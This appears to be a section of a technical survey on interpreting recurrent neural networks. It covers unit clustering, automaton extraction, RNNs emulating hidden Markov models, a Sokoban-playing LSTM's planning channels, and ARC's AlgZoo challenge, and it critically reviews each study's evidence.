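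RNNVis follows a sentence by summing each group's positive and negative activations separately at every word. Ming and colleagues separate them because a unit's positive and negative values generally mean different things, such as positive and negative sentiment. But two units in a group may have opposite signs for praise, in which case each sum would mix praise and complaints.

Another of their summaries doesn't have this problem. For a group $H$, the information preserved from the previous word is

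$$\beta_t = \sum_{j \in H} \lvert h_{t-1,j}\rvert \, \min\!\left(1,\ \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{h_{t,j}}{h_{t-1,j}}\right)\right)$$

A unit that goes from 0.8 to 0.6 contributes 0.6, one that goes from 0.8 to 0.9 contributes 0.8, and one that goes from 0.8 to −0.5 contributes nothing. Flipping the sign of both values doesn't change a unit's contribution. The sum can therefore show which groups keep their content through a sentence and which the network overwrites at each word.

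*Visual Interpretation of Recurrent Neural Network on Multi-dimensional Time-series Forecast* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2020) adapted the approach to networks that predict air pollution in Hong Kong. The inputs were hourly measurements such as wind speed or sulphur dioxide, each from a particular direction and distance. For each measurement, Shen and colleagues split the data into its lowest quarter, middle half and highest quarter, then compared a unit's activations in each part with its activations overall.

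Their score is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic). If a unit is below zero 50% of the time overall but 80% of the time when sulphur dioxide is low, the gap at zero is 0.3. The unit's profile contains the largest gap for every measurement, with statistically insignificant gaps set to zero. Rises and falls can't cancel in this score, but it doesn't show which occurred.

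Shen and colleagues compared clustering methods by silhouette score. K-means with ten clusters scored best for the units, and spectral co-clustering scored low. They attribute the low score to co-clustering's one-to-one pairing of unit groups with input groups, which doesn't suit units that respond to several kinds of input. The comparison somewhat favours k-means, because silhouette scores are higher for compact groups, which k-means is designed to find. Still, one-to-one pairing is equally unsuited to words that several groups of units respond to.

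One of the ten clusters had no strong links to any input group, perhaps because its units were only weakly active. Such a cluster probably collects units that fit nowhere else, and looking for its function would be a mistake. The width of a link in this tool is a sum over all pairs, so a large cluster can have a thick link just because it has many members.

The inputs are also correlated, because neighbouring regions tend to have polluted air at the same time. A unit that responds to one region will therefore seem to respond to the other, and a cluster of units may partly reflect the weather those regions share.

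### What drives a unit and what it affects

Almost all of these profiles describe what makes a unit active. Grouping units by their effect on the output can produce different clusters. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, compared the two approaches in small feed-forward networks trained on handwritten digits. They call information about what activates a unit "upstream" and information about its effect on the output "downstream".

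For each pair of hidden units, they calculated several similarity scores. Two of them, over $K$ test images, are:

$$S^{\text{up}}_{ij} = \lvert \operatorname{Cov}(h_i, h_j) \rvert, \qquad S^{\text{down}}_{ij} = \frac{1}{K}\left\lvert\, \sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{o} \frac{\partial y_o}{\partial h_i}\,\frac{\partial y_o}{\partial h_j} \right\rvert$$

The derivative $\partial y_o/\partial h_i$, taken at image $k$, measures how much output $o$ changes when unit $i$ changes slightly. Suppose two units in a text model are both active inside quotations, but one affects only the score of the closing quotation mark and the other affects only the scores of capital letters. Their upstream similarity is high, but their downstream similarity is zero.

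Lange and colleagues added one more measure of each kind, and used a raw and a normalised version of all four, which gave eight scores. For each score, they searched for the grouping of units with the highest modularity. Across 249 trained networks, the upstream scores mostly produced similar groupings, and so did the downstream scores, but the upstream groupings had little in common with the downstream ones. Lange and colleagues had expected all eight scores to give similar results.

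They also repeated the analysis on 500 untrained networks. Much of the agreement among downstream scores was already present in these, so it is not evidence of learned groups. The agreement among upstream scores appeared only after training.

Dropout raised modularity more than any other setting Lange and colleagues tried. This was another failed prediction, since they had expected dropout to lower modularity by spreading functions over many units. The number of clusters barely changed, but the units within each cluster became near-copies of each other, presumably so that one could stand in for another. High modularity can therefore mean that a network has many redundant units rather than parts with separate functions.

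Lange and colleagues leave recurrent networks to future work. A downstream score for a recurrent unit would have to include its effects on later outputs, both through other units and through its own memory. The mismatch could well be larger in recurrent networks, because a unit can store something long before the network uses it. Either way, clusters based on responses, timing or task variance need a separate test of how they affect the output.

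### Groups chosen before training

Tomoda and colleagues fixed two halves of the network in advance and penalised shared information between them, so they knew which groups a clustering algorithm should find. In the GRUs that separated two chaotic signals, they then used an algorithm to look for the grouping of the activity correlations with the highest modularity, without using the halves. They compared this grouping with the intended one by normalised mutual information, which is 1 for identical groupings and 0 for unrelated ones. It averaged 0.926 with the penalty and 0.018 without it.

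So the algorithm can recover groups that exist, which researchers can rarely check in a trained network. The standard deviation over the 20 runs was 0.224, which is large for a score that can't exceed 1. Nineteen runs near 1 and one near 0 would give about these figures.

The other experiment used a plain RNN with 40 units and gradual decay. The network had to remember two independent bits, each set by occasional pulses on its own inputs. All 20 runs succeeded both with and without the penalty. With the penalty, modularity for the two halves averaged 0.299 in the activity and 0.114 in the recurrent weights. Without it, modularity in the activity was about −0.02.

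In 10 of the 20 runs with the penalty, however, modularity in the weights stayed below 0.1. Tomoda and colleagues show one of these networks in detail. One half had lost most of its connections and produced mainly random noise, while the other half stored both bits. Noise shares little information with anything, so the penalty was low even though the halves didn't split the task. Low mutual information between two groups therefore doesn't show that each contributes to the task. Silencing one half at a time would test whether each does. If each half stores one bit, silencing either should destroy its bit, whereas silencing the noisy half of this network should have almost no effect.

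### Clusters in data without any

K-means returns $k$ clusters for any data. Suppose the profiles of many units are spread evenly along the line from (1, 0) to (0, 1), so that every degree of mixture between two tasks is equally common. These profiles form no groups, but with $k = 2$ the algorithm cuts the line in half and reports centroids at (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75), which look like two sets of specialists. The average silhouette is about 0.63, almost as high as the 0.66 of the six-neuron example, so a good silhouette score is weak evidence that clusters exist.

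A null model provides a baseline for the silhouette score. The simplest one shuffles each column of the profile table separately, which preserves each task's distribution of values but removes any tendency for the same units to take part in the same tasks. If the shuffled tables give silhouettes as high as the real one, those distributions alone can explain the clusters. An untrained network is a second baseline, as it is for ablations.

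Yang and colleagues used a third baseline to test whether the specialisation belongs to single units. They multiplied all the activities by a random rotation, which preserves the geometry of the network's states but mixes the units, and recalculated the fractional task variances. The resulting distributions were clearly different from the originals, so the specialisation they had found was aligned with individual units. Modularity scores on similarity tables also need a carefully chosen baseline. Lange and colleagues point out that the usual formula takes its chance level from randomly connected graphs, and it isn't obvious that this suits similarities between units.

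Clusters should also reappear when the analysis is repeated. One can calculate the profiles separately on two halves of the data, cluster the units in each half, and count how many pairs stay together. In the six-neuron example, six pairs share a group. If neuron 6 switches groups, only four of those pairs remain, so one borderline neuron can change the result considerably. Unit numbers don't correspond between networks trained from different random starting points, so one has to compare centroids and cluster sizes instead. Yang and colleagues made a similar comparison of fractional task variance, and the distributions from one network closely matched the averages across 20 networks.

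The last test is to remove the whole group and compare the damage to each ability with the damage from removing random groups of the same size. Removing a single unit may have little effect if other units hold the same information. Such units usually have similar profiles, so clustering is a reasonable way to find them and remove them together.

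## Clustering the states of the whole network

A network's recorded activations form a table with one row per time step and one column per unit. Clustering neurons compares the columns to find units that behave alike. Rows can be compared instead, to find time steps when the whole network is in a similar state.

Here is a made-up example, a network that reads 0s and 1s and reports whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even:

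| Step | Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Ones so far | Cluster of the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | odd | A |
| 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.9 | odd | B |
| 3 | 1 | −0.9 | −0.8 | 0.9 | even | C |
| 4 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | odd | A |
| 5 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.9 | odd | B |
| 6 | 1 | −0.9 | −0.8 | 0.9 | even | C |
| 7 | 0 | −0.9 | −0.8 | −0.9 | even | D |

Clustering the columns puts units 1 and 2 together because both track odd and even. Unit 3 records the last input, so it stays on its own. Clustering the rows gives four groups, one for each combination of odd or even with the last input.

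### From clusters to an automaton

Each group of rows can serve as one state of a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states and a rule that gives the next state from the current state and the input symbol. In the table, a 0 leads from A to B, and a 1 leads from B to C and from C back to A. A longer input would supply the missing transitions. States A and B can merge because both mean "odd", and from either of them a 0 leads to an odd state and a 1 to an even state. C and D can merge too. This merging, called minimisation, leaves two states, and a 1 switches between them while a 0 changes nothing.

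Ginn, Palmer and Hulden (2026), in *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers*, trace the method to work by Giles and colleagues in the early 1990s. They also cite Mike Casey's 1996 proof that a network that robustly learns a regular language (a set of strings that a finite automaton can recognise) must organise its state space to correspond to the automaton.

Hou and Zhou (2018), in *Learning with Interpretable Structure from Gated RNN*, applied the idea to gated networks that sort sequences into positive and negative:

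1. Run the trained network on a set of sequences and record the hidden state after every symbol.
2. Cluster the hidden states with k-means. Each cluster becomes a state of the automaton, and an empty start state is added.
3. Give each centroid to the network's own classifier. If the answer is positive, any sequence that ends in that state counts as positive.
4. For every symbol $s$, count how often it takes the network from cluster $i$ to cluster $k$, and call this number $N_s(i,k)$.
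5. Keep only the most frequent transition, $T(i,s) = \arg\max_k N_s(i,k)$.

If an input of 1 takes the network from cluster 2 to cluster 5 in 40 cases and to cluster 3 in 6, the automaton always goes to cluster 5, so it will sometimes differ from the network. Its accuracy is the share of sequences it classifies correctly, and its fidelity is the share on which it agrees with the network, whether or not the network is correct.

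### How many clusters it takes

Hou and Zhou compared plain RNNs, GRUs, LSTMs and minimal gated units (MGUs), which have a single gate. One task was to recognise the string 0110 among all strings of four digits. The other was to detect three zeros in a row in longer strings, which a hand-built automaton can do with four states. They increased the number of clusters until the automaton reached a target accuracy. These are averages over five training runs:

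| Network | Clusters for 100% on 0110 | Clusters for 70% on three zeros |
|---|---|---|
| MGU | 6 | 13.6 |
| Plain RNN | 11 | 72.2 |
| GRU | 11.2 | 159.4 |
| LSTM | 14.6 | 31.8 |

The GRU's average of 159.4 clusters is too low, because three of its five runs never reached 70% accuracy with up to 200 clusters and were counted as 201. Hou and Zhou conclude that a network needs gates, but as few as possible. Five runs on two toy tasks are weak evidence for that, and a much larger comparison gave a different result for the GRU.

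Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2023), in *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth*, trained networks on 59 regular languages for which they knew the smallest automaton. For each language, they trained four types of network (plain with tanh, plain with ReLU, LSTM and GRU) in three sizes, with two runs of each, for a total of 1,416 networks. They kept the 1,350 that were at least 80% accurate.

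Because they could run the true automaton alongside the network, they knew which of its states $q$ belonged to each hidden state. They scored each cluster by its ambiguity, which is the entropy of its mix of automaton states, scaled so that the maximum is 1:

$$\text{ambiguity} = \frac{1}{\log M}\sum_{q} p_q \log\frac{1}{p_q}$$

Here $p_q$ is the share of the cluster's hidden states that belong to $q$, and $M$ is the number of states in the automaton. Ambiguity is 0 if the whole cluster belongs to one state and 1 if it is spread evenly over all of them. The table below gives the average ambiguity, weighted by cluster size, and $n$ is the number of states in the true automaton. Mean shift is an algorithm that finds dense regions and determines the number of clusters itself, depending on a width setting.

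| Method | Mean ambiguity | Mean number of clusters | Networks with zero ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means, $k = n$ | 0.395 | 8.5 | 49 |
| K-means, $k = 2n$ | 0.200 | 16 | 209 |
| K-means, $k = 4n$ | 0.068 | 33 | 432 |
| K-means, $k = 8n$ | 0.018 | 67 | 783 |
| Mean shift, quarter width | 0.011 | 136 | 1,296 |
| Mean shift, eighth width | 0.005 | 391 | 1,331 |

The mean-shift results are less impressive than they look because the method can produce many small clusters, and a cluster with one member always has zero ambiguity. In the most extreme case, it divided about 2,500 hidden states into more than 1,400 clusters. K-means with $k = 8n$ reduced about 10,000 hidden states to 67 clusters on average and was still perfect for 58% of the networks, but its worst case had an ambiguity of 0.67. Muškardin and colleagues advise against relying on clustering alone where safety is at stake.

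The odd-and-even network suggests why setting $k = n$ works so badly. If it had a fourth unit that copied unit 3, the last input would account for more of the variation than odd and even do, and k-means with two clusters would sort the seven rows by last input. The cluster for a last input of 1 would contain two odd and two even rows, so its ambiguity would be 1. Four clusters would solve the problem. Muškardin and colleagues also built networks by hand that have one cluster for every pair of state and symbol. When they extracted automata from perfect clusterings of trained networks, the automata were larger than necessary but could be minimised to the true ones.

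van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, show how such surplus states can arise. They trained a plain network of 100 ReLU units on the odd-and-even task, using every string of up to ten digits, and extracted an automaton after each pass through the data. At first it grew into a tree with a separate state for every string. Around the time the training error reached zero, states began to merge. Once the automaton was finite, the network was right on strings of any length tested, up to 10,000 digits.

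Their explanation is that nearby hidden states get similar outputs, so gradient descent can sometimes reduce the error fastest by moving one state towards another that already gives the right answer. All 103,460 pairs that merged required the same outputs on every possible continuation. But many pairs that could have merged did not, since training does not require the smallest automaton.

### Why GRU states clustered best

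GRUs had the lowest ambiguity with every k-means setting that Muškardin and colleagues tried. In 88% of the 313 GRU experiments, linear classifiers could perfectly separate hidden states that belonged to different automaton states. This helps k-means because the boundaries between its clusters are also linear. When linear discriminant analysis, one of these classifiers, separated a GRU's hidden states perfectly, k-means with $k = 8n$ never had an ambiguity above 0.034.

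The range of the activations may partly explain why GRUs develop this geometry. Plain ReLU networks did worst, and Muškardin and colleagues point out that ReLU activations have no upper limit, whereas tanh units can settle near −1 and 1. A GRU's hidden state is also bounded. For LSTMs, they clustered the hidden state together with the cell state, which can keep growing.

### Accuracy and fidelity on harder data

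Hou and Zhou also extracted automata from networks that classify film reviews as positive or negative. Two clusters worked better than any larger number up to 20. The MGUs were 81.8% accurate on average, and their two-state automata were 70.1% accurate, with a fidelity of 74.9%. Clustering that also used each hidden state's position in its review raised the automata's accuracy to 74.0% and their fidelity to 77.8%. Most of the words that led to the positive state were ones like "wonderful" and "spectacular", and most that led to the negative state were ones like "dullest" and "confusing".

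Hou and Zhou suggest that such automata could replace networks where people need to trust the decision. A fidelity of 75% doesn't support this, because the automaton disagrees with the network on one review in four. Fidelity may be even lower on new reviews, because Hou and Zhou tested the automata on the same 200 reviews they built them from. A word that occurs only once in those reviews has a transition copied from the review in which it is tested.

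*Knowledge extraction from the learning of sequences* (Chraibi Kaadoud, Rougier and Alexandre, 2019) studies an LSTM with only eight values in its hidden layer, trained only on valid sequences to predict the next symbol. The sequences came from the Reber grammar, a small automaton that psychologists have used since 1967 to study implicit learning, and from an embedded version in which a symbol near the start determines one near the end. The paper labels each transition with its symbol and position to show when the network used it. For example, "X2" marks an X at step 2.

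With more than 100 clusters, the minimised automata accepted 85–100% of valid sequences from the Reber grammar and 87–100% from the embedded version. These percentages are a kind of recall, so an automaton that accepted every string would score 100%. Chraibi Kaadoud and colleagues kept every transition they observed, however rare, which increases the risk that their automata accept invalid sequences. The share of invalid sequences rejected would therefore be just as important. They also tried the method on sequences of 25 electrical components and asked experts to judge the result, which they describe as preliminary.

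Ginn and colleagues have the best results on real language, but they changed the network to get them. They wanted transducers, automata that also produce output, for tasks such as turning "run" into "runs". They used plain RNNs, and during training they penalised weights that would let small differences between hidden states grow. When a cluster had conflicting transitions for a symbol, they split it instead of discarding the rarer transition. Across 22 languages, their transducers correctly inflected an average of 76% of unseen test items, compared with 90% for transducers written by people.

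The results were not always easy to read. For Cebuano, the extracted transducer matched the human one at 86.5%, but it had 280 states, compared with 30. A reader can follow it step by step, but few people would call a diagram that large an explanation.

### The geometry of the centroids

The positions of the centroids are informative even without an automaton. In *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem*, Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2026) trained small networks to sort requests into seven intents, such as asking for the weather or playing music. The hidden state starts at zero and moves outwards as the network reads a sentence. The final states form seven clusters with silhouette scores of 0.72 to 0.81. The scores are about 0.5 when states from all time steps are included, so the states in the middle of sentences are less clearly separated.

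They measured how far each cluster's centroid lies from the initial state, and the cluster's radius, which is the average distance of its members from the centroid:

| Network | Units | Mean centroid distance | Mean radius | Radius ÷ distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 12 | 4.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| GRU | 20 | 5.33 | 0.82 | 0.15 |
| LSTM | 12 | 4.35 | 0.64 | 0.15 |
| LSTM | 20 | 5.72 | 0.86 | 0.15 |
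| Plain RNN | 12 | 4.14 | 0.79 | 0.19 |
| Plain RNN | 20 | 5.46 | 1.05 | 0.19 |

Within each network, the seven centroids are roughly equally far from the start. From 12 units to 20, these distances grow by a factor of about 1.32, and the cluster radii grow by a factor of 1.28 to 1.34. If every unit keeps the same typical activation, distances grow with the square root of the number of units, which gives a factor of 1.29. This is a simpler explanation than that of Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues, who take the growth as a sign that larger layers spread information more broadly. The larger networks have much the same arrangement at a larger scale, and their clusters are no better separated relative to their size.

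(The absolute distances are puzzling. With the usual tanh, no hidden state of 12 units can be more than √12, or about 3.46, from zero. The states may have been rescaled first, so the ratios are safer to use.)

The network can classify an intent poorly even when its states form a distinct cluster. In a second dataset, made up of airline enquiries, 74% of the examples had the same intent. Requests about flight numbers formed a fairly distinct cluster (silhouette 0.56), but the output weights for that intent pointed in a rather different direction from the cluster's centroid, and the F1 score was only 0.40. Requests about aircraft had a negative silhouette, but their output weights were well aligned with their centroid, and the F1 score was 0.71.

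### A sequence of steps without the units

A neuron-level map might show that unit 1 tracks whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even and that unit 3 records the last input. The automaton describes how each input changes the answer, which in this case switches on a 1 and stays the same on a 0. One can follow the automaton by hand on a new sequence and check its prediction against the network's output. Unlike unit numbers, automata can also be compared directly between two training runs.

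The automaton doesn't show what each unit does. Rotating all the hidden states mixes the units but doesn't change the distances between those states, so k-means finds the same clusters and the automaton stays the same. Comparing centroids recovers a little of this information. In the example, the odd and even centroids differ mainly in units 1 and 2, so those units are natural candidates for ablation.

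### Counters and continuous quantities

An automaton is a poor description of a network that stores an amount. Suppose a network counts from 0 to 9, adding one at each "a", and k-means divides the counts into "low" (0–4) and "high" (5–9). An "a" keeps the network in "low" when the count is 0 to 3 and moves it to "high" when the count is 4. Hou and Zhou's rule keeps only the more frequent transition, so the automaton never leaves "low". Keeping both transitions would let it move to "high" after any "a". Ten clusters, one for each count, would fix this example but would not be enough if the network counted past 9.

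*On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* (2018) shows that an LSTM can count without a fixed limit and that trained LSTMs dedicate particular dimensions to counting, while plain RNNs and GRUs with finite precision remain finite-state. Networks also track continuous quantities, such as the position in the line that one of Karpathy's cells tracked, or the running total of sentiment that Maheswaranathan and colleagues found. Hou and Zhou's two-state automaton cannot store a degree of sentiment such as "slightly positive".

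Kolen (1993) warned in *Fool's Gold* that extraction can return illusory finite-state descriptions, because networks can be sensitive to small differences in their starting state and the measurements are discrete. The method treats two hidden states in one cluster as the same, but they may lead to different answers many steps later.

Newer methods avoid choosing the number of clusters in advance. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, use the network as an oracle. They run it on chosen strings and revise the automaton when its classifications differ from the network's. Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, recover faithful automata for all the Tomita languages, a standard set of small languages of 0s and 1s. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from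 Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) extends extraction to continuous inputs, such as vectors of measurements, but this does not solve the separate problem of continuous memory.

A practical check is to repeat the extraction with longer and longer sequences. If the number of clusters needed for good fidelity levels off, a finite automaton is a reasonable description. If the number keeps growing, the network is probably storing a quantity, and a much shorter description may be that a single unit goes up by one at each "a" and down by one at each "b".

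## Small recurrent networks explained from their neurons and weights

A label such as "this unit counts the 'a's" is much more useful when the weights show why the unit counts. Researchers can then predict how the network will respond to a new input, or to a change in a unit or weight, and check the prediction. Three projects from 2025 and 2026 attempt this kind of explanation for recurrent networks that are either small or unusually regular.

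### A network that imitates a random process

A hidden Markov model (HMM) is a random process with a few states that an observer can't see. At each step it stays in its state or moves to another with fixed probabilities, and it produces an output whose probabilities depend on the state. Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, trained plain RNNs to produce the same kind of output and worked out how the networks do it.

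Their simplest HMM has two states and a 5% chance of switching at each step, so it stays in a state for 20 steps on average. One state outputs 1 in 99% of steps, the other outputs 3 in 99% of steps, and both output 2 in the remaining 1%. A typical sequence alternates between long runs of 1s and long runs of 3s.

The network analysed in most detail has 150 ReLU units and no bias terms. At each step it receives 100 new random numbers drawn from a normal distribution, which it can use to switch at unpredictable times. The training loss, the Sinkhorn divergence, pairs generated sequences with similar HMM sequences across a large batch and measures the distance that remains between them. Comparing each output sequence with a target step by step would not work, because two correct random sequences almost never match. After training, the networks closely matched the HMMs in how often each output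 occurred and which output followed which.

### Orbits kept going by noise

When Torre and colleagues switched off the random input to such a network, the activity always settled at a single point, although one might expect a separate resting point for each HMM state. With the input on, the hidden state moved in one direction around a closed loop, slowing in a separate region for each of the two common outputs and moving quickly between them.

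The single resting point is not very surprising, because in a ReLU network without biases or input, doubling the hidden state doubles the next one. Any resting point other than zero would therefore come with a line of others, so this network could not have had one isolated resting point per state. The same property determines how the size of the loop depends on the input. Doubling the random inputs doubles every activation but quadruples the variance of the input, so the radius should grow with the square root of the variance, whereas Torre and colleagues describe it as growing in proportion to the variance.

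They divided the loop into zones by how long it takes, on average, for the most likely output to change:

| Zone | Steps until the output changes | Effect of noise |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster | More than 8 | Decides whether the network leaves or stays |
| Kick-zone | 2 to 8 | Small differences can grow |
| Transition | Fewer than 2 | Almost none |

To check the effect of noise, they started 30 runs from the same hidden state and gave each run different random inputs. When that state was in a cluster, the runs spread apart, and some left the cluster while others turned back. When it was in a transition, the runs followed nearly the same path to the next cluster.

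### Six kick neurons

Six of the 150 units, which Torre and colleagues call kick neurons, appear to trigger the transitions. They form two groups of three, one for each direction of travel. Before the ReLU, a kick neuron's total input is strongly negative in the cluster the network is about to leave, close to zero in the kick-zone, and positive during the transition.

Suppose the total is −0.1 before the latest noise is added. Noise of 0.3 gives the neuron an activation of 0.2, while noise of 0.05 leaves it at zero. Deep inside the cluster, where the total might be −2, neither would activate the neuron.

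The recurrent weights explain how the neurons reach this threshold. Kick neurons excite the others in their own group and inhibit the opposite group. Two larger populations, which Torre and colleagues call noise-integrating, are connected in the same way, and each also excites one group of kick neurons and inhibits the other. Because each population excites itself, part of each random push persists to the next step, and pushes can add up until the kick neurons fire. The paper gives the populations' size as about 70 neurons, probably for both combined, since 70 each would leave only four units for the control experiment below.

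A kick neuron stays active in the cluster where the network arrives, so its activations alone would have suggested the label "currently producing 3s" or "currently producing 1s" instead.

Torre and colleagues tested the account by running the network for 60 steps from the same starting states and with the same random inputs, with and without a change:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Silence the kick neurons | The network stays in its current cluster |
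| Remove the noise that reaches them through the integrating population | The network stays in its current cluster |
| Double either of these | The network overshoots the opposite cluster |
| Change neurons outside the integrating populations | Switching continues |

Removing the noise gives better evidence that kick neurons trigger transitions than silencing the neurons does. Kick neurons stay active after the transition, so silencing them might stop the network from settling in the new cluster, whatever started the move. Silencing them only after the network has arrived could separate the two roles. If they are purely a trigger, the network should stay there. Counts of the transitions each change blocked would also help, since the paper shows only the resulting paths.

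The mechanism also raises a doubt about how well the network imitates the HMM. Torre and colleagues describe its switching as quasi-periodic and compare it to self-induced stochastic resonance, in which noise produces a fairly regular rhythm without any rhythmic input. An HMM has no such rhythm, because its chance of leaving a state is still 5% after 30 steps there. Most of the paper's measures compare single outputs or neighbouring ones, so they could miss this difference. The distance between whole network and HMM sequences could detect the difference, and that distance was reassuringly close to the one between two sets of HMM sequences. A histogram of how long the network stays in each cluster would be a more direct check.

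The same circuit appeared in networks trained on other HMMs. For an HMM with three states that can each lead to any other, the network had three loops, each connecting a different pair of slow regions, and the loops shared the same three groups of kick neurons. But for chains of three, four or five states whose output probabilities change gradually, the loop still had two slow regions, and the output weights were at a different angle to it. Clustering the hidden states of the five-state network might therefore suggest a two-state process.

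### Plans in a Sokoban network

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a grid with walls. Boxes can't be pulled, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied a network that learned the game from rewards, without a built-in model of the rules. The network's design comes from *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019), where a network of this kind solved 91.5% of medium-difficulty levels.

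The network has three LSTM layers and runs through them three times before each move. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel has one unit for each square of the 10 × 10 grid, for a total of 9,600 hidden units. The channels are connected by 3 × 3 blocks of weights called kernels. The network applies the same kernel at every square, so an explanation of one channel covers all 100 of its units.

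An earlier study of the network, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, used probes to read its plan and could predict box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. The 2025 study found that probes were mostly unnecessary, because individual channels already contain the plan. Taufeeque and colleagues looked through all 96 channels by hand and sorted them into groups:

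| Group | Channels | What high activation at a square means |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | A box will move from here in the channel's direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | The player will move from here in that direction |
| Combined path | 29 | A mixture of several directions |
| Next action | 8 | The player's next move |
| Entity | 8 | Mostly a target, sometimes a box or the player |
| No label | 21 | Unclear |

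The first three groups are the 59 "path channels". Some cover roughly the next ten moves, and others cover moves 10 to 50 steps ahead. The network needs both kinds when two boxes must cross the same square in different directions at different times.

The labels vary in quality. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to predict each channel's activations from the positions of objects and the future moves. The average correlation between predicted and actual activations was 66% for the box-movement channels, 48% for the combined channels and 40% for the unlabelled channels. The label of the combined channels, the largest group, therefore describes them only slightly better than having no label.

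### How the kernels build a plan

Suppose a box is on square 3 of a corridor and its target is on square 6. The correct plan is to push right from squares 3, 4 and 5. The input activates the "box right" channel next to the box and the target. One kind of kernel then extends the activation forwards, from square 3 to square 4, because a box pushed right from square 3 lands on square 4. Another kind extends it backwards, from square 5 to square 4, where the two parts meet.

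Other kernels let a path turn a corner by passing activation from one direction's channel to another's. Their weights are smaller, so the network tends to extend a path straight ahead and turn it only when necessary. Walls and targets contribute negative values that stop a path from running through them. The negative values spread along the same kernels, which erases a path that has hit a wall and lets an alternative grow. If two directions are still active at one square, their short-term channels inhibit each other until only the stronger one remains active.

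These kernels are averages over many individual kernels, so they can hide exceptions. Taufeeque and colleagues report that most of the individual kernels have a similar pattern, sometimes shifted or extended by a square or two.

### Testing the Sokoban account

To test which channels store the plan, Taufeeque and colleagues erased the previous step's values in one group of channels and let the network recompute them from its current input. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6% when they did this to the 59 path channels and by 10.5% when they did it to the other 37 channels. The larger number of path channels doesn't explain the difference, because doing the same to 37 randomly chosen path channels still lowered the share by 41.3%.

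They also edited channels to make the player take a different move. Editing the box-movement channels worked in 86.3% of cases, slightly more than the 82.5% for the 2024 probe. Editing the agent-movement channels worked in 53.2% of cases, far more than the probe's 20.7%.

Three experiments tested the planning mechanism itself:

- In a level with two equally good paths, they set the kernels between the "box down" and "box right" channels to zero. Both paths then stayed active, as they should if those kernels make the directions compete.
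- They made the negative values at obstacles positive. In cases from 512 levels, this stopped the neighbouring part of the plan from fading 85.1% of the time in long-term channels, but only 48.9% of the time in short-term ones, where negative values have other uses.
- They started the network with two half-finished paths, of 13 and 7 steps, each two squares short of completion. The network chose the longer one. When the longer path had three squares left and the shorter had two, it chose the shorter.

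The last result is good evidence for the account, because a network that measured the length of each path would have chosen the shorter one both times. The network usually finds short paths because they take fewer steps to complete.

Another experiment used levels much larger than those in training, where activation faded before the plan was complete. Multiplying the recurrent kernels by 1.2 let the network solve zigzag levels of up to 25 × 25 squares, compared with 15 × 15 before. Scaling only the kernels of the path channels didn't work as well, so the improvement doesn't show that path extension alone was too weak.

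The Sokoban network's memory also works differently from that of the language model Lakretz and colleagues studied, whose number units hold a value by keeping their forget gate near 1. Replacing the Sokoban network's forget gates with their average values lowered performance by less than 3%, while replacing its hidden state with average values left it unable to solve any level. The network evidently keeps its plan mainly by regenerating it through the recurrent weights.

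Taufeeque and colleagues found similar channels and kernels in four more networks trained from different random starting points. They still can't explain when the network switches from one box to another, or why moving an obstacle slightly sometimes changes the chosen path.

### Very small networks and a stricter standard

In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released *AlgZoo*, a set of tiny RNNs and transformers, as a challenge to interpretability researchers. The networks have 8 to 1,408 parameters and are trained on simple algorithmic tasks. ARC has spent most time on plain ReLU networks that take a list of numbers and output the position of the second largest.

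ARC counts an explanation as complete only if it lets a reader work out the network's accuracy from the weights, without running the network on examples. The explanation must also be compact. To measure this, ARC adds up, in bits, how many facts about the weights the reader has to check and how surprising each one is, then compares the total with the amount of optimisation that training needed to find those weights.

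The smallest of the three networks that ARC describes has two neurons and takes two numbers as input. In a hand-built version, the first neuron ends at the second number minus the first, and the second neuron ends at the first minus the second, with negative values set to zero. For the list 3, 5, the neurons end at 2 and 0. The output weights turn these values into scores of 2 for the first position and −2 for the second, so the network correctly outputs the first position, which holds the second-largest number.

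The trained version has the same arrangement of signs, but its weights are slightly off. ARC used those weights to derive an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate, using about 40 bits. For a network with four neurons and 98.5% accuracy, ARC used approximate symmetries to estimate the accuracy about as efficiently as by testing random inputs.

The third network has 16 neurons, reads ten numbers, and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC can explain five of its neurons fairly well. Neurons 2 and 4 form a small circuit that tracks the largest number so far. At each step, neuron 2 takes the sum of both neurons' previous values, and neuron 4 takes the new number minus that sum, or zero if the result is negative:

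| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 |

Neuron 2 holds the largest number before the latest one, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number raised the maximum. Three more neurons compare the latest number with the maximum of the whole list so far, or of the list with one recent number left out. ARC used this idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand that is 99% accurate, but most neurons in the trained network don't correspond to neurons in the hand-built one. Most of the trained network's other 11 neurons are more densely connected, and the small errors in each approximation add up. None of this yields an adequate estimate of the trained network's 95.3% accuracy.

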